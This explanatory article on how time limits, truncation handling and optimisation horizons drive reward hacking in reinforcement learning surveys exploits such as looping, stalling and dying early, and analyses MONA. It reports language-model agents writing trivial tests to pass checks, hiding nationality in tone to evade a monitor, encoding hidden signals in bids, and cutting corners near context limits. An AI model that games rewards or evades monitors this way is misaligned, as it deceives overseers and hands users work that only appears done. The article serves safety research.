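If bootstrapping at timeouts works, an agent should be able to learn from short episodes how to behave in much longer ones. Pardo and colleagues tested this with PPO on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker. They stopped training episodes after 300 steps but let test episodes run for up to a million. The agents that bootstrapped at timeouts did much better than standard PPO, even when standard PPO was trained on 1,000-step episodes, and the Hopper agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. (The paper's introduction gives Hopper's training limit as 200 steps, a figure that also appears in the introduction to the 2017 workshop version and may be left over from earlier work.) But when the limit is part of the task, a Hopper agent with a clock learns to throw itself forward at the end.

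The Infinite Cube Pusher task has no natural ending. The agent controls a ball and gets one point each time it pushes a cube to a target, which then moves elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. Most of the reward for being well placed to reach a second target therefore came after the training cap, and standard PPO gave it no value. The agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets in the tests than the standard PPO agent.

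Pardo and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment on *experience replay*, which means storing past steps and learning from them again. In this gridworld, the agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal, and the episode stops after 200 steps. When timeouts counted as endings, larger stores of past experience made learning much worse. When the agent bootstrapped at timeouts, it learned faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. Pardo and colleagues explain that timeouts happen in different places as the agent improves, so old records of them become misleading. The sign of the reward probably matters too. When timeouts count as endings, running out of time produces a target of −1, the same as reaching the goal, so the agent learns to value a timeout far from the goal as highly as success.

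Other work on robots has found smaller benefits or benefits that depend on the task. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bootstrapping at timeouts raised the total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground, although the robots could learn without it. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) used a different algorithm and averaged ten runs of each treatment. The gains were largest for two simulated animals, Ant and HalfCheetah, that often lasted until the 1,000-step limit. An agent that usually falls over before the limit has few timeouts, so bootstrapping at them makes less difference.

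*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that reuse old data. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) includes another treatment, which sets the final state's target to its current estimated value so the interrupted step neither raises nor lowers the estimate.

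The same question arises when researchers evaluate a trained policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) uses "truncation bias" to mean the error of assuming that a robot that ran out of time would never have reached its goal. That assumption makes the policy look worse than it is.

### The same exploit under both treatments

In the worked example, the honest route earns 100 points on step 50, and the loop earns one point per step after 20 steps of set-up. The honest route ends in termination, so the treatment of timeouts doesn't affect its value. An agent in the loop is still looping when the episode reaches the cap. With γ = 0.99, the values at the first step are as follows:

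| Cap *T* | Honest route | Loop, timeout as an ending | Loop, timeout bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.1 | 21.3 | 81.8 |
| 100 | 61.1 | 45.2 | 81.8 |
| 200 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 81.8 |
| 1,000 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

At a cap of 100 steps, changing only the flag reverses which strategy is better. The same happens at every cap from 50 to 156 steps. At longer caps, the loop is better under both treatments, and by 1,000 steps the difference between the treatments has disappeared. At γ = 0.96 or 0.9, the flag doesn't change which strategy is better.

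The figure of 45.2 is the discounted sum of the rewards in a single capped run. An agent without a clock that bootstraps at every step except the timeout would learn a lower value. If all 80 rewarded steps of the loop look the same to the agent, one update in 80 comes at the timeout, and the loop's estimated value settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 79/80), or 44.7, instead of 100. Discounting that over the set-up gives 36.6 at the first step, so the honest route still wins, by a wider margin than the sampled return suggests. If the program bootstraps at the timeout but mistakenly uses the first state of the next episode, each timeout appears to lead to another 20 steps of set-up. The loop's value is then about 71, which is still enough to beat the honest route.

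Counting timeouts as endings can therefore hide an existing loop. With the cap at 100 steps, a developer who corrected the faulty line of code would make the loop the better strategy without changing the reward. Raising the cap to 157 steps instead would have the same effect.

The flag matters just as much when designers end episodes on purpose to stop an exploit. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes agents that were supposed to find dangerous situations for a mobile robot but instead collected reward by repeatedly creating medium-risk ones. Ending the run when an agent stayed in the robot's scanner zone for too long without a collision reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The researchers then rewarded only the riskiest moment of each run instead of the total, and found no more reward hacking in their test runs. In the worked example, a rule that stopped the loop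 at step 40 would cut the loop's value from 81.8 to 14.9 if the program flagged the stop as a termination. If the program flagged it as a truncation and bootstrapped, the value would stay at 81.8 and the rule would give the agent no reason to avoid the loop.

Bootstrapping can also make an exploit look better than it is. At a cap of 100 steps, about 45% of the loop's bootstrapped value comes from rewards after step 100, which no training episode reaches. Suppose the loop stops giving points after step 150, and the agent's observations don't indicate this. The loop is then worth 59.6, slightly less than the honest route, but its estimated value stays at 81.8 and training still favours it. Pardo and colleagues warn that the method depends on reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting states when short episodes can't explore the whole environment. Starting some episodes well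 into the loop would reveal that the points run out.

Another remedy is to lengthen episodes until the missing rewards hardly matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the step limit until the discounted sum of the remaining rewards falls below a chosen tolerance. If no reward exceeds *r*ₘₐₓ, this sum is at most *r*ₘₐₓγⁿ/(1 − γ) after *n* extra steps. For a loop that gives one point a step with γ = 0.99, it takes 459 extra steps to bring this bound below one point. That is a lot of extra computation when the original cap is 100, but the agent would then experience the points ending instead of extrapolating as if they continued.

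### How close the experiments come

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent in a single hackable environment under both treatments, so the reversal at 100 steps is an inference from arithmetic. Reda and colleagues compared treatments of timeouts and, in a separate experiment, varied the bonus that a walking robot receives at each step for not falling over. With a bonus of 5 instead of the usual 1, the robot learned to balance and never stepped forward. Balancing is a reward loop that lasts until the time limit, so the treatment of timeouts ought to affect its value, but they didn't combine the two experiments.

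Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Hopper, where they compared two agents trained without discounting that both treated timeouts as endings. The agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive, while the agent with a clock learned to move forward. Mishandling the time limit can therefore accompany a degenerate strategy, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because both agents handled timeouts the same way.

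Emergency stops provide the clearest test of the flag itself. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) took a policy that could already land a simulated spacecraft and continued training it with an added reward of zero at every step, which should have left it unchanged. When they marked each emergency stop as a termination, however, the policy learned to put avoiding stops above everything else, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They attribute this to the loss of all further reward after a termination, which outweighs any other consideration. They avoided the problem by treating stops as truncations and keeping the next state's value in the target. An agent can avoid an emergency stop by acting differently, whereas a fixed time limit arrives whatever the agent does, unless it finishes first.

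Flagging every ending correctly doesn't remove the incentive to loop. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn by imitation, with a reward that depends on how closely their actions resemble an expert's. One common version of this reward is never negative, so an agent that finishes the task gives up any reward it could have earned by continuing. In a three-state example with γ = 0.99, repeating the first step before finishing earns more reward than finishing directly, unless the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the last step's. Under the usual reward formula, it is about 63%. With this reward, a simulated robot arm failed completely at its tasks despite 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues then had the algorithm learn a reward for the state after a genuine ending instead of assuming it was zero, and the arm quickly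 learned to imitate the demonstrations.

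## Exploits that use the clock or the end of the episode

When a time limit is part of the task, the usual advice is to include the time remaining in the agent's observations. Pardo and colleagues call an agent with this input *time-aware*, and they use two small problems to show why the input is needed. The same input lets an agent delay a harmful action until the episode is about to end, when the harm no longer counts against its reward.

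The Last Moment problem has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump for one point. Jumping lands it in a trap that it can't leave, where it loses a point on every further step. The episode lasts *T* steps whatever the agent does, so the best plan is to stay for *T* − 1 steps and jump on the last one. An agent without a clock can't tell which step is the last, because every step looks the same. When *T* is 3 or more, jumping with any fixed nonzero probability at each step gives a negative average return, so this agent does best to stay put and earn nothing.

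The jump increases total reward only because the episode stops. If the run continued for another 100 steps, the time-aware agent would finish with −99. An agent that bootstraps at timeouts would account for rewards after the timeout. With γ = 0.99, it would value the trap at −100 and the jump at 1 − 99 = −98, so it would never jump.

In the second problem, Queue of Cars, the agent is stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from its exit. If it stays in the queue, it has a 50% chance of moving up a slot at each step. If it tries to overtake, it has an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. It gets one point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. With 18 steps left, an agent that always waits reaches the exit 59% of the time, and one that always overtakes reaches it about 35% of the time. With 12 steps left, the figures are 7% and 34%. Pardo and colleagues'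 time-aware agent learned to take more risks when it had little time left for the remaining distance. Agents that weren't given the remaining time learned fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that varied between training runs.

The agent has learned to risk collisions to reach the exit before the deadline. This is sensible if the exit really closes then, but pointless if the deadline only resets the simulator.

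### What the clock changed on 19 control tasks

Pardo and colleagues also trained PPO on 19 standard simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. With γ = 0.99, the time input improved results on several tasks. On Walker and Humanoid, the two agents often performed equally well at first, but then the one without the time input stopped improving. As these agents get better, they fall over less, so more of their episodes reach the time limit and state aliasing gets worse. With γ = 1, training without the time input often failed completely.

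In the one-legged Hopper task, with a cap of 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues compare to a photo finish. The dive adds distance, so it is the right choice when the goal is to get as far as possible in 300 steps. But if the simulation continued, the agent would fall and the episode would terminate, which makes the dive a bad habit for a robot that has to keep going.

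*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of programs that satisfied an objective as written but not as its designers intended, includes a similar trick. In 1994, simulated creatures bred for speed grew very tall and fell over. A single fall covers a limited distance, so this works only if the speed test is short.

Hiding the clock doesn't prevent reward hacking in Hopper, however. The agent that trained without a clock and with γ = 1 stood still for the whole episode to collect its bonus for staying alive, whereas the other agent wasted only the last moments.

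### Looping first and finishing last

In the worked example, an agent that entered the loop could never finish the task. Suppose instead that it can reach the finish from the loop in 30 steps. The set-up takes 20 steps, so an agent that leaves the loop immediately still finishes on step 50, as it would on the honest route.

A time-aware agent can now collect both rewards. Under a cap of 100 steps, it spends 20 steps on set-up, collects 50 points from the loop, leaves with 30 steps to go and earns 100 points for finishing on the last step, for a total of 150. Without discounting, it earns *T* + 50 points under a cap of *T* steps.

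| Cap *T* | Finish at once | Never leave the loop | Loop, then finish on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 150 |
| 200 | 100 | 180 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 980 | 1,050 |

The break-even cap falls from 120 steps to 50, so the exploit increases total reward whenever there is any time to spare. It is also harder to spot. Someone would soon investigate an agent that never leaves the loop, because it fails every episode, but an agent that loops and then finishes has a success rate of 100%. The main sign of trouble in the logs would be that every success comes on the last possible step.

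A fixed policy without a clock can't time its exit from the loop. If every lap looks the same, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state either leaves at the first opportunity or never leaves. A randomized policy can instead leave with some probability at each step. Under a cap of 100 steps, the best probability is about 1 in 19, which earns 111 points on average and misses the finish in about 6% of episodes. Under a cap of 200, any chance of leaving lowers the average return, so the best policy without a clock stays in the loop, earning 180 points and never reaching the finish.

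But removing the clock from the observations may not stop the agent from tracking time. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the time limit never changes, elapsed time is as useful as remaining time, and an agent can measure elapsed time for itself. A network with memory could count its steps. Other observations, such as the distance covered, may also indicate the time. A language-model agent can usually see a record of its earlier turns.

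Discounting can remove the incentive to delay finishing even when the agent sees the clock. One more step in the loop gains a point but delays the 100 points for finishing, which reduces their discounted value by 100γ²⁹(1 − γ). That reduction is more than a point when γ is between about 0.940 and 0.984, the same range in which the honest route beat the endless loop. An agent trained in this range should head straight for the finish under any cap. At γ = 0.99 it should loop until the last moment and then finish. At γ = 0.9 it should never leave the loop, because the next 30 steps of looping are worth more than a finish 30 steps away.

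### Hiding the clock and varying the cap

The case for letting the agent observe the remaining time is strongest when the task has a real deadline. The designer can then deal with last-moment behaviour through the reward, for example by penalizing a fall that would happen just after time runs out.

When the time limit is only a convenience, it makes more sense to hide the clock and bootstrap at timeouts. The dive and the last-second jump then no longer increase the agent's return, if its value estimates are accurate enough to include the fall and the trap. This doesn't help with the loop, because the points it would earn after the timeout now count too. In the worked example at γ = 0.99, the agent would loop forever instead of looping and then finishing.

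Another possible remedy is to draw a new cap at random for each episode and keep it hidden. Suppose every cap from 50 to 99 steps is equally likely. Each extra step in the loop gains at most one point but lowers the chance of finishing in time by two percentage points, an average loss of two points. The agent therefore does best by finishing at once and earning 100, even if it can count its own steps. If it could see each cap in advance, it would average 124.5 by finishing on the last step.

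A range of caps deters looping only if it starts close to the time an honest agent needs and is narrower than *H*/*r*, here 100 steps. If the range runs from 80 to 129 steps, the agent can safely loop for 30 steps before it leaves, and it earns 130. If it runs from 50 to 249, the agent loses only half a point on average for each extra step, so it again gains by looping. On a real task, honest agents don't all take the same time, so a range that starts low enough to deter looping will also cut off some honest attempts.

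Random caps on episode length could make the problem worse if the agent sees the time remaining, because it would practise with many deadlines and could learn a general rule for finishing on the last step of any of them. Pardo and colleagues note that time-awareness suits tasks with varying limits, but their comparison used a fixed limit for each task. The case for hidden random caps therefore depends on the arithmetic rather than on their experiments.

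### Dying early and stalling

Many episodes end because of something the agent does, such as crashing or walking out of bounds. No rewards or penalties follow, so ending the episode is better than continuing if the agent expects to lose points, and worse if it expects to gain them.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal on step 50 but loses *c* points for every step. It can also end the episode on its first step by walking off the edge, losing only *c*. An agent that always reaches the goal earns 100 − 50*c*, so leaving is better only if *c* is above about 2. A beginner that stays for 50 steps but reaches the goal in only one attempt out of ten averages 10 − 50*c*, so leaving is better once *c* is above about 0.2. A penalty too small to make a trained agent leave can therefore teach a beginner to leave on the first step, which gives it no practice at reaching the goal.

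Irpan (2018) describes a case in an essay on why reinforcement learning is difficult. A colleague was training an agent to navigate a room, and going out of bounds ended the episode with no extra penalty. Negative rewards were common and positive ones were hard to get, so the agent learned to leave quickly. Irpan heard the story second-hand, but it is plausible because ending the episode early would have given the agent a higher return than staying and collecting more negative rewards.

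An obvious fix is to penalize leaving. In the example with *c* = 1, the beginner expects −40 from trying and −1 from leaving, so the penalty for leaving must exceed 39 points. If the designer also removed the per-step penalty, the agent could avoid both the penalty for leaving and the risk of an accident by standing still until the timeout.

*Specification Gaming Examples* describes agents that die early and agents that prolong the episode. An agent playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. A program called PlayFun died on purpose in Bubble Bobble because the game then moved it to the place where new lives begin. In Q\*bert, an agent trained with evolution strategies lured an opponent into following it off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat this indefinitely.

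PlayFun is better known for pausing Tetris indefinitely, which according to Kotaku it did just before the last piece would have filled the screen. A copy of the Go program AlphaGo learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. A simulated pancake-making robot threw its pancake as high as it could to keep it off the ground longer. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge found a sequence of actions that kept it in the treasure room at the end of a level, where it could collect unlimited points.

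A time limit would end each of these runs, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive to stall. If a timeout scores zero and losing at Tetris scores less, pausing is still the better choice. In the pancake and treasure room examples, the limit determines how much reward the agent can get by stalling.

### What endings give away in imitation learning

An agent can also appear to have learned from an expert when it has mostly learned from the rules about when episodes stop. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a network called the *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The agent's reward depends on *D*, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action is the expert's. One common reward, −log(1 − *D*), is never negative, and another, log *D*, is never positive. The first encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and the second encourages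 the agent to end it, whatever the expert did. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first effect *survival bias* and the second *termination bias*.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much an agent could learn from this bias alone. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave *D* = 0.5 for every action, so with the first formula the agent received a reward of about 0.69 at every step. On Hopper, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It saw no demonstrations, but it did better than an agent that learned by copying the expert's actions directly. The episode ends when Hopper falls, so a constant reward for each step is enough to teach the agent not to fall. A good score on this kind of task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from the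 expert.

Some methods use a reward that can be positive or negative, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), but this doesn't solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator can easily pick out the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

The remedy that rescued their robot arm changes what an ending is worth. In the standard mathematical description, an agent that finishes an episode enters an *absorbing state*, where it stays for ever and receives nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator set the reward there too. If that reward is *r*ₑₙ𝒹, the return from the final step becomes

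$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 times *r*ₑₙ𝒹. An untrained discriminator would now give a reward of 0.69 per step both before and after a fall. Every policy would have the same return of about 69, so the agent would have no reason to stay upright until the discriminator had learned something from the expert.

Using this formula directly made training much less stable, so they instead added the absorbing state to the recorded experience, with an extra input to mark it, and let the algorithm learn the state's value gradually. Their procedure adds the state only after a termination, not a timeout, so it must be able to distinguish the two.

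The correction also has weaknesses. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that a task may have several endings, only some of which count as success. If much of the reward comes from being in the absorbing state, an agent may collect it by reaching an unsuccessful ending. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the correction turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires changes to the environment.

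### Language models that know their budget

Developers increasingly tell language-model agents how much of their budget is left. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI models on accounting tasks, one model had a stated budget of 1,041,660 tokens for the run, received an updated figure at each step, and had instructions to submit whatever it had for partial credit if it ran out. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduced a module that shows an agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain, in the hope that the agent would adapt without further training.

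Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an early example of a model whose behaviour changed near a perceived limit. Researchers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that the model hurried as it approached the end of its *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. Fortune (2025) reported that it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it predicted that it would run out of space, even when it had plenty. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave precise but wrong figures.

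Anthropic saw the same habit, known as "context anxiety", in its own long coding runs. Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space didn't stop it, so the engineers started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. With Claude Opus 4.5, they found that the habit had disappeared and the restarts had become "dead weight" (*Scaling Managed Agents*). The habit might come from training that failed every run that overflowed its context, since this would reward wrapping up early, but these accounts don't establish the cause.

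Agents also need to judge how much work remains, and they do this poorly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by five leading models in four environments, then replayed each run up to successive points and asked the same model how much more budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the budget they needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last 20%. An agent with this bias would tend to leave the loop in the worked example too late and miss the finish, even with an accurate clock.

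Stopping runs as soon as the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Letting an agent give up can therefore be useful, as long as the reward doesn't favor giving up over trying.

The most direct evidence on training comes from Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. Each episode had a budget of steps, tokens or app calls, drawn at random from a fixed set, and the agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. They didn't discount rewards, so any pressure to finish early came from the budget.

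Before training, models that were told their budget often failed to complete tasks within it. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model succeeded on only 37% of tasks and the smaller one on 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but the model still often exceeded its budget, and it used similar amounts whatever the budget was. When exceeding the budget lowered the reward, the models learned to plan. The larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. On AppWorld, training with this penalty also worked for budgets not used in training, and under step budgets it carried over to a different set of tasks.

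The exact penalty affected how the models behaved near the limit. One rule gave zero to any run that overspent, even if it completed the task, and a harsher rule gave −1. An agent that is nearly out of budget can stop, which scores zero under both rules, or continue, with a probability *p* of finishing in time and 1 − *p* of overspending. Continuing has an expected score of *p* under the first rule, so it always makes sense to try. Under the second, the expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*), so the agent should give up whenever its chance is below 50%. The results fit this reasoning. The harsher rule generally produced the fewest overspent runs, but its success rate within the budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 for the milder rule. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher rule may have made the models hesitant near the limit.

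Cutting training episodes off at the budget did even worse, with an average gap of 7.6 points. A model that never exceeds the budget in training can't learn from what happens when it does, whereas under the milder rule, exceeding the budget counts against the actions that led to it. Most of these comparisons used a single training run per method, so the ranking could change with more runs.

This training combines random budgets with a visible counter, which in the worked example would teach an agent to finish on the last step of any budget. Lamb and colleagues' agents had nothing to gain by waiting, because the basic reward was one point for completing the task and zero otherwise. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a reward that a model could collect along the way, to test whether a language model would learn to loop for that reward and finish the task only at the end.

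## Choosing how far ahead training looks

A designer can also shorten the optimisation horizon without changing the episode or its clock, so that training reinforces an action only for rewards that follow soon after it. Many exploits need preparation that earns no immediate reward. If the later reward comes too late to count, it doesn't reinforce the preparation.

### Exploits that take one step or several

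Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot gets a good rating for agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy earns a high return through two or more steps that work only in combination. The loop in the worked example is multi-step because the agent can't collect the points without first taking 20 set-up steps, which earn nothing by themselves.

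A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could act on, so whether a hack takes one step or several depends on the training setup. An agent that writes trivial tests in one turn and a program that passes them in the next is hacking in two steps, but it would be hacking in one step if it wrote both in a single message.

Multi-step reward hacking is usually harder to catch than single-step hacking, because early steps can weaken the checks on later ones and a long strategy can take the agent into situations no one has thought about. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A baffling strategy that wins at Go is a good one, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is only a proxy, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling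 strategy that scores well is a discovery or an exploit.

### How MONA removes the incentive to prepare

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Myopic optimization means scoring each action only by the reward for that step, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

A short horizon can make reward hacking worse if the designer changes nothing else. Suppose training in the worked example counts only the next *M* rewards. If *M* is between 21 and 49, training counts the loop's first points but not the 100 points for finishing, so it favors the loop. If *M* is 20 or less, neither strategy earns any reward within the horizon from the starting point, so the agent has no reason to prefer finishing.

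MONA therefore adds a second reward, the *approval*, which is an overseer's judgement of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In state *s*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings or a hand-written rule, but must not base the approval on what the action actually led to.

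The agent acts through whole episodes as usual. The training program then splits each episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the policy as if each step were its own episode.

Suppose the overseer in the worked example gives one point of approval for each step towards the finish and none for setting up the loop. Under a cap of 200 steps, ordinary training without discounting or approval favours the loop, which earns 180 points, over the honest route, which earns 100. MONA favours the first honest step, which earns one point, over the first step of set-up, which earns none. It ignores the 180 points that would come later, so the overseer doesn't need to know that the loop exists. But if the agent entered the loop by accident, every further step would earn a point immediately, and MONA would reinforce those steps.

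Farquhar and colleagues state the general result using a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from an action to a reward that counts towards that action's score. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, they stop at the current step's outcome, reward and approval. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, but none to set up high reward or approval in later steps.

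### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues first tested MONA on two tasks of two steps each, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, but only the latter used the second step's reward to reinforce the first step.

In the coding task, a separate model scored the agent's ten tests for validity and correctness, but not for covering the whole problem. This score had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing the tests. Narrow tests therefore did not lower the score, and they made the larger reward easier to get.

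After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking heavily. Asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less proxy reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Because the model would otherwise have had little left to learn, the researchers had told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this instruction subtly affected its exploration.

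In the loan task, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised references to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while finances predicted it 70% of the time. The agent gained one point for a right decision and lost one for a wrong decision, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points if it ignored nationality.

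The ordinary agents scored more than that and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agents' rewards fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about as well as they could without using nationality, and the swap didn't affect them.

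The penalty for mentioning nationality did not cause the agent to hide it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

A third task shows that agents may not learn a strategy even when training gives them an incentive to. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. Ordinary training rewarded them for the whole series, so they could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They often tried to coordinate, sometimes by hiding their limits in the digits of their bids, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues think the training setup probably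 caused this and treat the result as inconclusive.

### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues could vary the optimisation horizon directly in Camera Dropbox, a grid puzzle. The grid is four cells by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, the episode continues after the other goes in, and the agent can then push the blocking box into the hole too.

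The proxy reward is one point per box, minus 0.01 for each step, in an episode of up to 50 steps. The intended objective, which the agent doesn't see, gives one point for the first box and deducts one for each further box. The step penalty can't deter the hack, because cancelling the second box's point would take 100 extra steps and the episode has at most 50.

The researchers used *value iteration*, which calculates the best actions for a given number of steps ahead, so the results show what each horizon rewards and don't depend on what an agent happens to explore. They varied the horizon *M* from 1 step (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). For the approval, they calculated how good each state was for a policy that does the task as intended, then added random noise with a standard deviation ε of 0, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9, where 0 represents a perfect overseer.

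With perfect approval, the agent did the task as intended at a horizon of one step. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. With noisier approval, an agent with a short horizon often failed to get any box into the hole. At longer horizons it did the task as intended, and at still longer ones it blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

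Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. It still hacked less than an agent whose overseer gave very noisy approval.

The safe range of horizons depends on how much longer the exploit takes than the intended solution. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three partly transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. A larger grid lengthened both the intended solution and the exploit, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In a real task, the designer doesn't know how long the shortest exploit takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

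Over ten PPO runs of each method, neural networks trained on the puzzle in the ordinary way learned to block the camera, while those trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour. When MONA training started from a policy that already blocked the camera every time, the policy unlearned this in about as many steps as MONA took to learn the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove an exploit the agent has already learned, as well as keep the agent from discovering it.

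*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the results files DeepMind released for the PPO experiment. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures are a check on the published comparison, but they don't come from new training runs.

Heath's own training runs used a learned approval instead of the ideal one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the estimates. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this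 result isn't evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Discounting and the loss of true reward

Farquhar and colleagues built Camera Dropbox around a known exploit, so it can't show how much the horizon matters in problems without a planted exploit. Karwowski and colleagues provide some evidence from randomly generated problems. The true return fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 runs.

Those runs varied many settings at once, so the researchers studied γ in a separate set of random problems, with 8 to 64 states and γ drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. They again recorded the true return's drop from its peak, on a scale from 0 to 1. The line that best fits their results is

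$$\text{drop} = 0.0033 + 0.0070\,\gamma$$

The average drop therefore rises from about 0.3% of the scale when γ is near 0 to about 1% when γ is near 1. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak (*r* ≈ 0.07). γ accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the drop (*R*² ≈ 0.01), so knowing it hardly helps predict how much a particular agent will lose.

The drop also misses some harm, because it measures only how far the true return falls from its peak. If the true return climbs to 0.9 and slips to 0.8, the drop is 0.1. If it never rises above 0.2 but never falls either, the drop is zero. A short-sighted agent could therefore have a small drop because it never did well.

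The true return used the same γ as the proxy, so at γ = 0.5, damage 20 steps later has about a millionth of its full weight. The result supports only the claim that short-sighted agents lose slightly less of a true return that is itself short-sighted. It doesn't show that a lower γ protects longer-term objectives.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves in place

The main drawback is reduced capability. An agent trained with MONA almost always earns less proxy reward than one trained on the full return, because it learns only strategies that look good to the overseer. For example, such an agent probably wouldn't have learned AlphaGo's surprising move.

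Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future return under the best possible policy, the MONA agent still learns a policy that maximizes the environment's reward. If the approval equals the future return under an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. These proofs assume that the overseer can calculate such returns. If the environment's reward is itself hackable, approval that tracks it perfectly will also reward the hacking, which is why the approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that did the task as intended.

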